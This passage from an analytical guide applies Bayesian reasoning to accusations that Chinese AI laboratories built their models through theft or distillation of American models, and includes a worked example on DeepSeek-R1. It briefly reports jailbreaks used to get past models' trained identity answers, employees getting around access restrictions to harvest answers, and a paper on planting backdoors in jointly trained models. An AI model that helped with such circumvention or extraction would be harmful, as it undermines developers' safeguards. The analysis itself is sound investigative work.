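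Two of the study's findings point the other way. Relatively few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the benefit, so a single theft can matter far more than the average suggests. The returns were also larger in industries already close to West Germany's level, presumably because their engineers could understand and use what they received. The leading Chinese AI developers are similarly close to their rivals, so theft should help them more than it would help a beginner, even though they need it less.

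### How quickly AI laboratories match one another

The speed with which a rival catches up is often what makes people suspect theft, so it helps to know how quickly laboratories catch up when nobody suspects them. Reasoning models are a good test. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available model trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, on 12 September 2024. It published the results but kept the method largely to itself. Other developers then released their own first reasoning models, and DeepSeek followed its preview with the full R1:

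| Developer | Model | Released | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 2.3 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 2.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 5.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 |

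The three American followers took three to five and a half months. A four-month lag is therefore ordinary and doesn't by itself suggest theft. The Chinese previews came sooner, but they were weaker than o1, and a developer can choose to release an unfinished model early.

The American laboratories are an imperfect control group. Engineers move between them all the time, and xAI, for one, has distilled OpenAI's models. The series therefore shows how quickly competent developers follow when they have every ordinary advantage, including a few that a Chinese laboratory may lack, but not how quickly they would follow in isolation. All of them had also probably begun similar work before September 2024, in which case their development times were longer than the lags.

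Developers can follow even faster once someone publishes the method. In a November 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that some Chinese laboratories had started building foundation models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many Chinese companies took only six months to roughly match the best open models. They had DeepSeek's free paper and weights to learn from.

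Estimates of China's overall lag depend heavily on how it is measured. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) measured how far Moonshot's Kimi-K3 was behind the best American models when it came out in July 2026. The gap was 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives heavy weight to short programming jobs and tasks where the model acts as an agent. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months on an index from the research group Epoch AI, which accounts for the difficulty of each test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) used Artificial Analysis scores to put the best Chinese open model about three months behind. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind.

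All of these estimates measure how long ago American models reached the level that Chinese models have now. scaling01 also estimated that the two fastest-improving Chinese developers would need a little under nine months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a stronger model announced in April 2026. An analyst who says that China is "five months behind" should say whether that means the time since American models reached China's current level or the time China would need to catch up.

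The lag between two releases can also understate how long a thief would have had to work with stolen material. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. A thief inside the company's network could have started then, while a competitor relying on public information would have had to wait until April.

It is also unclear why the gap has been closing. scaling01 found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since sometime between August and October 2025, and considered whether large-scale distillation might have begun around then. But he doubted that the change in pace was a good way to date distillation, and he listed other explanations. Following is easier than leading, because the leader has shown what works. Developers can train specifically for well-known tests. And studying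 the two fastest Chinese laboratories means selecting the ones whose gambles succeeded. None of these explanations requires theft, and at least the first would apply to any follower in any country.

### A dispute that can't be counted yet

Some recent cases can't be counted as either theft or independent discovery. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 of its AI agents had found in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work, as Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding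 tool during the previous two months, and the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

If OpenAI is right, this is a striking example of convergence. If Buckmaster is right, it's closer to knowledge carried by people, since hearing that a method looks promising can save months of work even if nobody copies anything. The correctness of the proof doesn't help decide between these accounts. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force, which shows that they had serious work of their own, but it doesn't show what OpenAI knew in the summer.

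It is sensible to leave an unresolved case out of the count and record the omission. But if analysts drop every unresolved case, the ones that remain are those with unusually good evidence. Independent inventors often have notebooks and drafts that prove their independence, while competent thieves try to leave no evidence. A base rate built only from settled cases will therefore probably understate how common theft is.

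### Choosing a comparison class

A prior depends on which cases the analyst treats as comparable. In the patent study, courts found copying in 1.76% of all cases and in under 1% of computer and software cases, but in 26% (33 of 129) of the decisions where the patent owner alleged copying. All three figures are correct, so an analyst could make theft look likely or unlikely by choosing which one to use.

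The third would be reasonable if the analyst knew only that an American company had made a formal accusation. Starting at 26% because of the accusation and then listing the accusation as evidence would wrongly count it twice. Similarly, if the comparison class is "fast-following models", the prior already includes the fact that the rival caught up quickly, so the analyst can't use it again. A good class is one the analyst can define before looking at the details of the case.

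The reference class also has to match the hypothesis. "A Chinese spy took something from an American AI company" probably deserves a high prior, given the number of investigations. "This model would not have reached this level by this date without stolen weights or unpublished methods" deserves a much lower one, because several more things must have happened for it to be true.

For that second hypothesis, one can build a range from the patent figures. Courts find copying in something like 1% to 2% of disputes. That rate seems to need three adjustments, all of them judgments. Much copying goes undetected, so the true rate may be two to five times as high. A rival state with a capable spy service might copy up to 50% more often than ordinary companies do. And one can easily copy something without depending on it, so perhaps only half of the cases would qualify, though nearly all of them could.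 Multiplying the low ends gives 1% (1% × 2 × 1 × 0.5), and multiplying the high ends gives 15% (2% × 5 × 1.5 × 1).

The AI cases are too few to improve on this. No one has publicly proved that any of the six developers in the table of reasoning models relied mainly on stolen files. Even if 39% of such developers did, and investigators always caught them, there would still be a 5% chance that all six were innocent. Six cases are enough to cast doubt on the view that most fast followers are thieves, but too few to choose between 1% and 15%.

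A prior of 1% to 15% for theft as the main cause therefore seems defensible, with 5% as a reasonable working figure if the analyst needs one. Most of that probability should go to stolen methods, since weights are harder to take. An analyst might start near the top of the range if the developer has close ties to a spy service and the skill to use what it received, and near the bottom if several other teams had already matched the advance or someone had published an equivalent method. The remaining 85% to 99% covers distillation and knowledge carried by people, as well as the developer's own work. Distillation needs a separate prior, considerably higher than the one for theft, because it is so common among AI companies.

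The range of starting odds is wide, so an analyst should run the calculation with both ends. When the alarm that flags 80% of stolen models and 10% of the rest goes off, a prior of 1% rises to 7%, and a prior of 15% rises to 59%. An analyst with no other evidence can't honestly tell a minister whether theft is likely.

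## Working out what each piece of evidence is worth

A prior is only a starting point. How far evidence should move it depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if another is true. If an alarm flags 80% of stolen models and 10% of the rest, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 8. A ratio above 1 favours the first hypothesis and a ratio below 1 favours the second. Evidence with a ratio close to 1 barely helps to distinguish them, however widely it is reported.

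To use the ratio, the analyst turns the prior into odds. A 5% probability of theft means odds of 1 to 19, because 5 cases in 100 involve theft and 95 don't. Then:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The alarm turns odds of 1 to 19 into 8 to 19. Dividing 8 by 27 (8 + 19) gives a probability of 30%, the same answer as counting the flagged models. If a second, unrelated test then gives a ratio of 0.5, the odds fall to 4 to 19, or 17%.

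People often estimate only the top half of the ratio, which is how well a fact fits theft, and forget to ask how well it fits other explanations. For example, a company accused of stealing code would almost certainly deny it whether or not it was guilty, so the ratio for a denial is about 1.

### Reports that repeat one another

An analyst can multiply ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose she puts the odds of theft at 1 to 9, or 10%, and then receives two reports of theft. Each would turn up 80% of the time if the theft was real and 20% of the time if it wasn't, so each has a ratio of 4. If the reports rest on separate evidence, the odds become 16 to 9, or 64%. If both repeat the same informant, the second report adds nothing, and the odds are only 4 to 9, or 31%.

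Most real reports are only partly independent of earlier ones. Suppose the second author had a 60% chance of repeating the first report, whether or not the theft happened, and a 40% chance of investigating properly. The second report would then appear 92% of the time if the theft happened (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8) and 68% of the time if it didn't (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2). Its likelihood ratio would be 1.35, compared with 4 for a fully independent report, and the two reports together would put the probability of theft at 38%.

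Public accusations of distillation may not be independent of one another, because the accusers can share information. OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese developers in February 2026. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also promised to share intelligence about the campaigns with American companies. The companies can exchange warnings through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, although fear of antitrust law has limited this, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). An accusation made after April may therefore draw on earlier ones, and an outsider can't tell how much.

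They shouldn't all be treated as one report, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic each watch their own systems and each saw DeepSeek there. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest answers, according to an earlier Just Security article. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" of Chinese companies using distillation to extract American capabilities (written testimony, Toner 2026). She is surely right that they did this.

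The American companies can't tell from their logs how much distillation helped the Chinese companies, because the training took place on the Chinese companies' computers. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues for sanctions but concedes that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory.

### What the usual indicators are worth

The table below gives rough figures for nine kinds of evidence. These are judgments rather than measurements, so an analyst should substitute her own and see whether the conclusion changes. Like the list of hypotheses, the columns describe what the developer needed. "Theft" combines stolen weights and stolen methods, and "own work" means the developer needed neither theft nor distillation.

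| Evidence | Probability if theft | If distillation | If own work | Ratio of theft to own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs show the developer collecting another model's answers in bulk | 35% | 80% | 35% | 1 |
| A known intrusion at a laboratory that held the relevant files | 20% | 4% | 4% | 5 |
| An insider caught copying such files, with a link to the developer | 15% | 1% | 1% | 15 |
| Catching up within six months | 80% | 80% | 60% | 1.3 |
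| A very low claimed cost | 45% | 45% | 30% | 1.5 |
| The model names itself as another company's | 30% | 45% | 20% | 1.5 |
| The developer's earlier papers lead up to the method | 30% | 45% | 75% | 0.4 |
| Dated records of dead ends | 10% | 30% | 50% | 0.2 |
| Outsiders reproduce the result from the published method | 35% | 25% | 70% | 0.5 |

Logged extraction is excellent evidence that a developer distilled, but only moderate evidence that it needed to. Even Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open models, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. Many developers who would have managed without distillation will therefore appear in the logs, so logged extraction is only about 2.3 times as likely if a model depended on distillation as if it was the developer's own work (80% versus 35%). The logs are not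 evidence that files were stolen.

An intrusion or an insider can be much stronger evidence if it connects to the developer and the capability in question. Spies break into many companies, so an intrusion somewhere in the American AI industry would be unsurprising whichever hypothesis is true. Linwei Ding's conviction wouldn't justify a ratio of 15 in a case about a language model either, because he copied designs for data centres and had no known link to the companies that make China's best models.

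People give too much weight to how quickly a rival catches up. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones for another six months (Fortune, 2026). Their surprise may mean that Moonshot had secret help, or that they had underestimated Moonshot.

A low claimed cost is also weak evidence, because honest developers and thieves both like to look efficient, and either can report a small number by counting only the final training run. Low cost and high speed tend to go together, so multiplying 1.3 by 1.5 would overstate their combined weight as evidence.

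Models sometimes give the wrong name when asked who made them. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank, describes an experiment led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They used jailbreaks to get past several Chinese models' trained answers about their identity. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then called itself Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said OpenAI had created it. In January 2026 users noticed Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 calling itself Claude too, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. This suggests that Claude's answers were in the training data, but a model can also pick up the name from the huge number of chatbot answers people have posted on the web. A careful distiller would also delete the name before training, so the test mainly detects careless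 ones.

The last three rows favour independent development. A series of papers that gradually approaches a method is hard to fake afterwards, because other people have dated copies. But a laboratory that did most of the work itself could still have stolen the final step. Dead ends are better evidence, since a laboratory with a working recipe has little reason to spend months of computing time on approaches that fail. Outsiders who reproduce a result show that the published method is enough to produce it, but not where the developer got the method. Their success is evidence against distillation only if they didn't use a stronger model's answers.

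### Evidence that is missing, interested or planted

Failing to find evidence also has a likelihood ratio. If investigators find a known insider in 15% of theft cases and 1% of independent development cases, they find none in 85% and 99% of those cases, which gives a ratio of 0.86. Finding no insider is therefore very weak evidence against theft, and lowers a 5% probability of theft only to 4.3%.

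A laboratory's silence counts for more when a theft would have been hard to miss. If a laboratory would notice and report 60% of thefts of its model weights, its silence has a ratio of 0.4. Copied documents are harder to detect. Google took 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads, so the analyst might put the chance of a report within the first year at 10%, which gives a ratio of 0.9. Silence is therefore decent evidence against stolen weights but very weak evidence against stolen methods. The same reasoning applies when signs of independent work are missing. The lack of any record of dead ends slightly favours theft, but only if the developer usually publishes its failures.

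A claim from an interested source is weak evidence if the source would probably have made it even if it were false. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the main public source of figures. Anthropic sells Claude in competition with the companies it accused, and it supports export controls on chips. It argues that people wrongly take fast Chinese progress as proof that the controls don't work, when the progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic might well have said this even if distillation had helped only a little, so the statement has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. The counts of exchanges deserve more trust. They are specific, and other companies could contradict them. Anthropic also attributed strikingly few exchanges to DeepSeek, the best-known of the three developers, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were inflating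 its figures.

China's denials carry about as much weight as any other denial. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, rejected new American accusations in September while acknowledging that she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, but also defended distillation as a common practice and pointed out that American companies distil Chinese models. Though not an admission, the ministry's statement is more informative than Mao's, because a government sure of its companies' innocence would have less reason to defend the practice.

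Concessions that hurt the speaker's case generally deserve more weight than claims that help it. Kratsios wanted to show that distillation was a serious threat, but according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he also wrote that the distillers could not replicate the full capabilities of American models. If he is right, distillation can't explain all of a rival's real progress, though it might explain why a rival's AI looks better on tests than it is.

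The possibility that evidence was planted most weakens the items that look strongest. Suppose a document would turn up 50% of the time after a theft and 1% of the time otherwise, a ratio of 50. If there is also a 4% chance that somebody would plant it whether or not there was a theft, the probabilities become about 52% and 5%, and the ratio falls to about 10. The analyst should therefore ask who could have produced the item and who would gain from it.

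Anthropic attributed one campaign to Moonshot partly because information attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anyone can read those profiles, so an impostor could in principle have copied the details, which makes the match weaker evidence than it first appears. Nothing suggests that anyone did this, and Anthropic also had other technical indicators. A developer could likewise fake evidence of its own innocence by writing up "failed experiments" after the fact, so the dates of the records matter, and records held by outsiders are better than the developer's own.

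Deliberate marks could become better evidence. In September American agencies advised AI companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). If a company hid a pattern in those answers and an independent laboratory later found it in a rival's model, the model would be much less likely to have learned it from web pages than it would be to have learned a wrong name that way. The company would have to record the pattern with a third party beforehand, or critics could say it had chosen the pattern after looking at the rival's model. The Next Web points out that the practice would also give worse answers to innocent customers who came under suspicion.

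### The advisory of September 2026

The most serious official accusation came on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. Six developers are accused: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the six took billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". That cautious phrase doesn't mean that Beijing directed anything.

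The agencies also write that the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns indicate that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development, not a supplement to it. They are treating what the companies collected as evidence of what the companies could not have done without it. The inference works only if large-scale collection is much less likely when distillation is just a supplement. It probably isn't, because collecting answers is cheap compared with training a leading model, so a developer would collect many even if they helped only a little.

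Anthropic's counts make the inference from scale to dependence look weaker. Of the exchanges it attributed to the three developers, DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% (about 150,000) and MiniMax for nearly 80% (13 million). If scale measured dependence, MiniMax would have depended on Claude about 87 times as much as DeepSeek did. The agencies may have seen far more DeepSeek traffic on other companies' systems, but they apply the same conclusion to all six companies, and the only public figures vary enormously from company to company.

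Alibaba is an even harder case. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported for Reuters that Anthropic later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That is about 640,000 a day, enough to match DeepSeek's entire count in under six hours. Yet Alibaba may need the data least. Kevin Xu, an investor who visited most of China's leading laboratories, argued in his newsletter Interconnected that independent developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distil because they lack good data, while a laboratory inside a large technology company can use data from the rest of the business. He wrote that Anthropic had not yet caught any laboratory inside a large technology company doing this. Either Xu is wrong about who needs distillation, or the amount a company collects is a poor guide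 to its need, and both may well be partly true.

### How much the answers could have helped

Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, is the most useful attempt to estimate the benefit. He judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. He compared this with Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, whose developers used 20 billion tokens to teach it to follow instructions. On that comparison, Moonshot and MiniMax had enough material to improve their models noticeably.

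He still didn't think distillation was a crucial factor, mainly because of how developers now train their best models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds that succeed more likely. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so a developer can't replace them with Claude's. Distilled answers mostly help before this stage, by giving the model a reasonable starting point. Developers can also reach that point more slowly without distilled answers, by letting the model practise and keeping its best answers, or by paying human experts to write examples.

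There are two decent replies to this. One is that a strong model can act as the grader, as Anthropic says Claude did for DeepSeek, and a grader can influence a lot of training with few words. Lambert considered this but thought DeepSeek was probably only experimenting, because it had spread its access too widely for a live training run. The other reply is that saving time matters even if the developer would eventually have reached the same capability. Lambert accepts that distillation can bring massive improvements in a skill for which a developer has no training pipeline of its own. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, likewise warned that China's AI developers could remain "an even faster follower" (CNAS (2026)), which could be true even if distillation is not central to how they build their models.

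Xu expected the loss of distillation to set the independent laboratories back temporarily. One team had told him that Chinese data suppliers were poor, but he thought a better data industry would appear if there was demand for it. Both he and Lambert hold policy views that fit their estimates. Lambert in particular builds open models with distilled data and opposes a crackdown. His token arithmetic doesn't depend on his opinions, though, and anyone can redo it with different assumptions.

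Cheung's study is good evidence that Chinese researchers, including military ones, are interested in distillation. It is weak evidence of how the six companies build their products, because most of the papers it reviews are by academic and military researchers, often working with old models such as GPT-3.5. It also supports the agencies less than its summary suggests. The summary calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models, but the conclusion calls its role "not decisive". Some of the citations also need checking. Three footnotes seem to have been swapped with one another, and a paper that Cheung presents as work on hiding distillation is, judging by its title, about planting backdoors in models that several parties train together.

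The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. K3 then beat Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard run by the testing company Arena. Arena's chief executive told The Information that the model challenged the idea that Chinese developers advance simply by distilling. Xu thinks a distilled model can never be more capable than the model it was distilled from, which would make K3's result strong evidence of other work. Lambert disagrees, citing a Claude Sonnet model that overtook the larger Claude Opus and that he believes Anthropic had distilled from Opus. If he's right, K3's lead on one leaderboard is weaker evidence of other work, but it still suggests that Moonshot can do more than copy.

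To estimate what the advisory is worth, suppose the analyst leaves theft aside and gives a 30% prior to the hypothesis that one of the six companies would have fallen well short without distillation. The table's figures for logged extraction give a ratio of 2.3, which raises the probability to about 50%. That is a meaningful increase, but far from enough to apply "critical core" to all six companies without qualification. The agencies may have secret evidence from inside the companies, such as training records. If that evidence brought the ratio to 5, the probability would be 68%. A minister with access to it should ask to see it, because the public argument from scale isn't strong enough to support the claim.

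A company's progress after it loses access to its teacher model would be better evidence. If progress stalled for many months, distillation was probably central. But a developer can switch teachers. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covers allegations that the two companies turned to OpenAI's model after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. The test would work only if all the strong American models became unavailable at about the same time.

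### Checking the advisory's costs and dates

The agencies call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation. But DeepSeek stated in its V3 report that the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The missing data may not have cost much either. At Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens. Anthropic's list price for Claude Sonnet's output in 2025 was $15 per million tokens, so the data would have cost at most about $56,000, or 1% of the training figure. Ten times as much data would have added only 10% to that figure. The exchanges may relate to later models than V3, but they give an idea of the scale.

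The dates are a bigger problem. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a list of American models to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after both:

| Date | DeepSeek release | American model on the agencies' list |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | |
| 24 February 2025 | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
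| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | |
| 22 May 2025 | | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 | |
| 9 July 2025 | | Grok 4 |
| 5 August 2025 | | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 7 August 2025 | | GPT-5 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | |

Reading "R1 and V3" to include later versions would make the claim possible for V3, since DeepSeek could have used both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for V3.2 in December, but not for R1, which DeepSeek last updated in May. This reading also requires "mid-2025" to be a mistake for late 2025. DeepSeek could somehow have gained access to test versions before their release, but it would have needed Claude Sonnet 4.5 about three months early, and even that would have been long after the original R1. The most likely explanation is probably that the agencies compiled a list of every American model from which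 DeepSeek collected answers during 2025 and attached it to the names of DeepSeek's two most famous models.

If so, the agencies could be right about the collection but wrong about its purpose. An error that anyone can find by comparing dates should also make an analyst slightly less confident in the details that outsiders can't check.

The list is nearly useless as evidence about the original R1, so an analyst should give it a likelihood ratio close to 1. The only models on it that clearly existed before January 2025 are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and neither was a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher for a model like R1, isn't on the list. The agencies separately state that DeepSeek used distilled data for R1, and the analyst should weigh that statement on its own.

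## A worked example on DeepSeek-R1

The question in this example is what mainly explains the reasoning ability DeepSeek-R1 had in January 2025. It does not cover how DeepSeek got its chips or built its later models. R1 is a good case to practise on because DeepSeek published its method in unusual detail and OpenAI publicly accused it of distillation. The probabilities below only illustrate the method. They are rounder than those in a real assessment would be, and they are not estimates of what DeepSeek did.

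### How DeepSeek says it trained R1

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that could continue text but had not been trained to answer questions. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, describes how it then used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic. At each training step, the model attempted 32 problems 16 times each. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains. The model could also earn a reward for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

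The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other 15 attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and ignore the format reward. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the four correct ones and less likely to write answers like the other twelve. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. This training never uses an example of good reasoning written by a person or a stronger model.

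DeepSeek trained a model it called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. During that training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult exam for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and first trained it on a few thousand readable worked examples. It then used reinforcement learning, trained the model on about 800,000 further examples, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says where the examples came from in the supplement to the version that *Nature* later published, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). For the first few thousand, human annotators and DeepSeek-V3, the finished chat model built on the same base, rewrote correct answers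 from R1-Zero. About 600,000 of the later examples were correct answers from a half-trained version of R1.

The supplement also gives scores for each model, including OpenAI's o1:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
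| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |

R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's ability in mathematics and science. If DeepSeek described R1-Zero's training accurately, another company's answers could have done little to produce that ability. But R1's rating on Codeforces, which measures programming skill, is 585 points higher than R1-Zero's, and the gain came from stages that, unlike R1-Zero's training, used worked examples. If DeepSeek secretly used an American model's answers, they could have made the most difference to R1's programming ability.

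### What outsiders could check

*Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper on 17 September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. When the referees asked about OpenAI's accusation, DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. This denial is fairly narrow, since it covers only reasoning examples and only OpenAI's models. The referees could not check the denial because DeepSeek did not publish its training data.

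Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at the AI company Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure that R1 hadn't been trained on OpenAI's answers. But other laboratories had tried to replicate the method, and he thought their results showed that the method was probably good enough without those answers. This evidence is useful, but a method that improves a small model may not be enough to bring a very large one to o1's level. Those laboratories also started with their own base models, which may have picked up other companies' answers from the web.

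DeepSeek acknowledges in the *Nature* supplement that V3-Base, R1's base model, was trained on some web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, and says it did not add such material on purpose. It also gives July 2024 as the cutoff for the base model's knowledge, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview. So V3-Base could have learned a good deal from GPT-4 but, if that date is right, hardly anything from OpenAI's reasoning models.

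DeepSeek tried to address this problem by applying its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba released in August 2024. Reinforcement learning brought that model to 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-trained version. Evidently, a model can learn to reason better without seeing o1's answers. But 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%, so the experiment doesn't show that the method was enough to produce R1.

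The date of this experiment matters more than its score. DeepSeek writes that it conducted the experiments "prior to the launch" of o1. If it ran them before then, it had a working version of the method before OpenAI released a reasoning model, which would be strong evidence of independent work. But the phrase may only mean that the Alibaba model came out before o1. That seems more likely, because DeepSeek also reports the small model's score on the 2025 AIME, which took place in February 2025. A dated training log would settle which reading is correct.

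The record of DeepSeek's earlier work has the same weakness. Its researchers had introduced GRPO in February 2024 in a paper on mathematical reasoning, so R1 had a precedent in the company's own work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research ideas developed, traces a plausible path from that paper to R1. It notes that DeepSeek also described failed attempts without saying whether they came before or after R1-Zero, so these attempts are weak evidence of independent work.

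### What OpenAI accused DeepSeek of

OpenAI made its accusation within ten days of R1's release. *OpenAI Accuses DeepSeek of Knowledge Distillation* (Yadav, 2025) summarised the first reports. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" for the claim, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, was reportedly investigating whether anyone had misused OpenAI's data. OpenAI, Sacks and Microsoft probably all relied on the same OpenAI and Microsoft logs, so an analyst should count them as one source.

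OpenAI gave more detail in a February 2026 memo to a House committee, writing that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models and obtain outputs for distillation" (quoted by Just Security). The memo was mainly about how DeepSeek was training R1's successor, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026). It is therefore only indirect evidence about R1, though a company that distils in 2025 may well have done so in 2024 too.

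By that spring, some people in Washington were treating the accusation as an established fact. Yusuf Mahmood told the same committee in written testimony that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack "in early 2025 to create its model R1". DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so an attack that year would have come very late in R1's development. He probably meant that the accusation became public in early 2025. He also noted that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve R1, but external data need not come from another company's model. The advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026 adds little about the original R1, since most of the models it lists came out later.

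### The eight steps

Analysis of competing hypotheses, as Heuer set it out, has eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations.
2. List the important evidence and assumptions, including evidence that is missing.
3. Put both in a matrix and judge each item of evidence against every hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses where necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to separate them.
5. Rank the hypotheses by the evidence against them.
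6. Check how far the ranking depends on a few items that might be wrong.
7. Report how likely every hypothesis is, including the unlikely ones.
8. Say what future evidence would change the conclusion.

For step 1, Heuer recommends bringing together analysts with different backgrounds, because people are bad at thinking of every possibility by themselves. He also warns that more than seven hypotheses may be unmanageable. This example uses the earlier list, with stolen weights and stolen methods combined to keep the matrix small:

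- H1, theft of weights or unpublished methods
- H2, distillation
- H3, own work on published research
- H4, knowledge carried by people

As before, H1 and H2 mean that R1 would have fallen well short without the stolen material or the American model's answers. A real assessment would separate the two kinds of theft and allow for "something else".

For step 2, the example uses three items of evidence: DeepSeek published a method that others have replicated, American companies reported that DeepSeek had extracted their models' answers, and nobody knows of any theft of weights. The third is an absence of evidence, which Heuer says analysts often forget to list. Here it is some evidence against theft, because OpenAI could download R1 and compare it with its own models. OpenAI had good reason to report a match, but it accused DeepSeek of distillation instead.

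### Filling in the matrix

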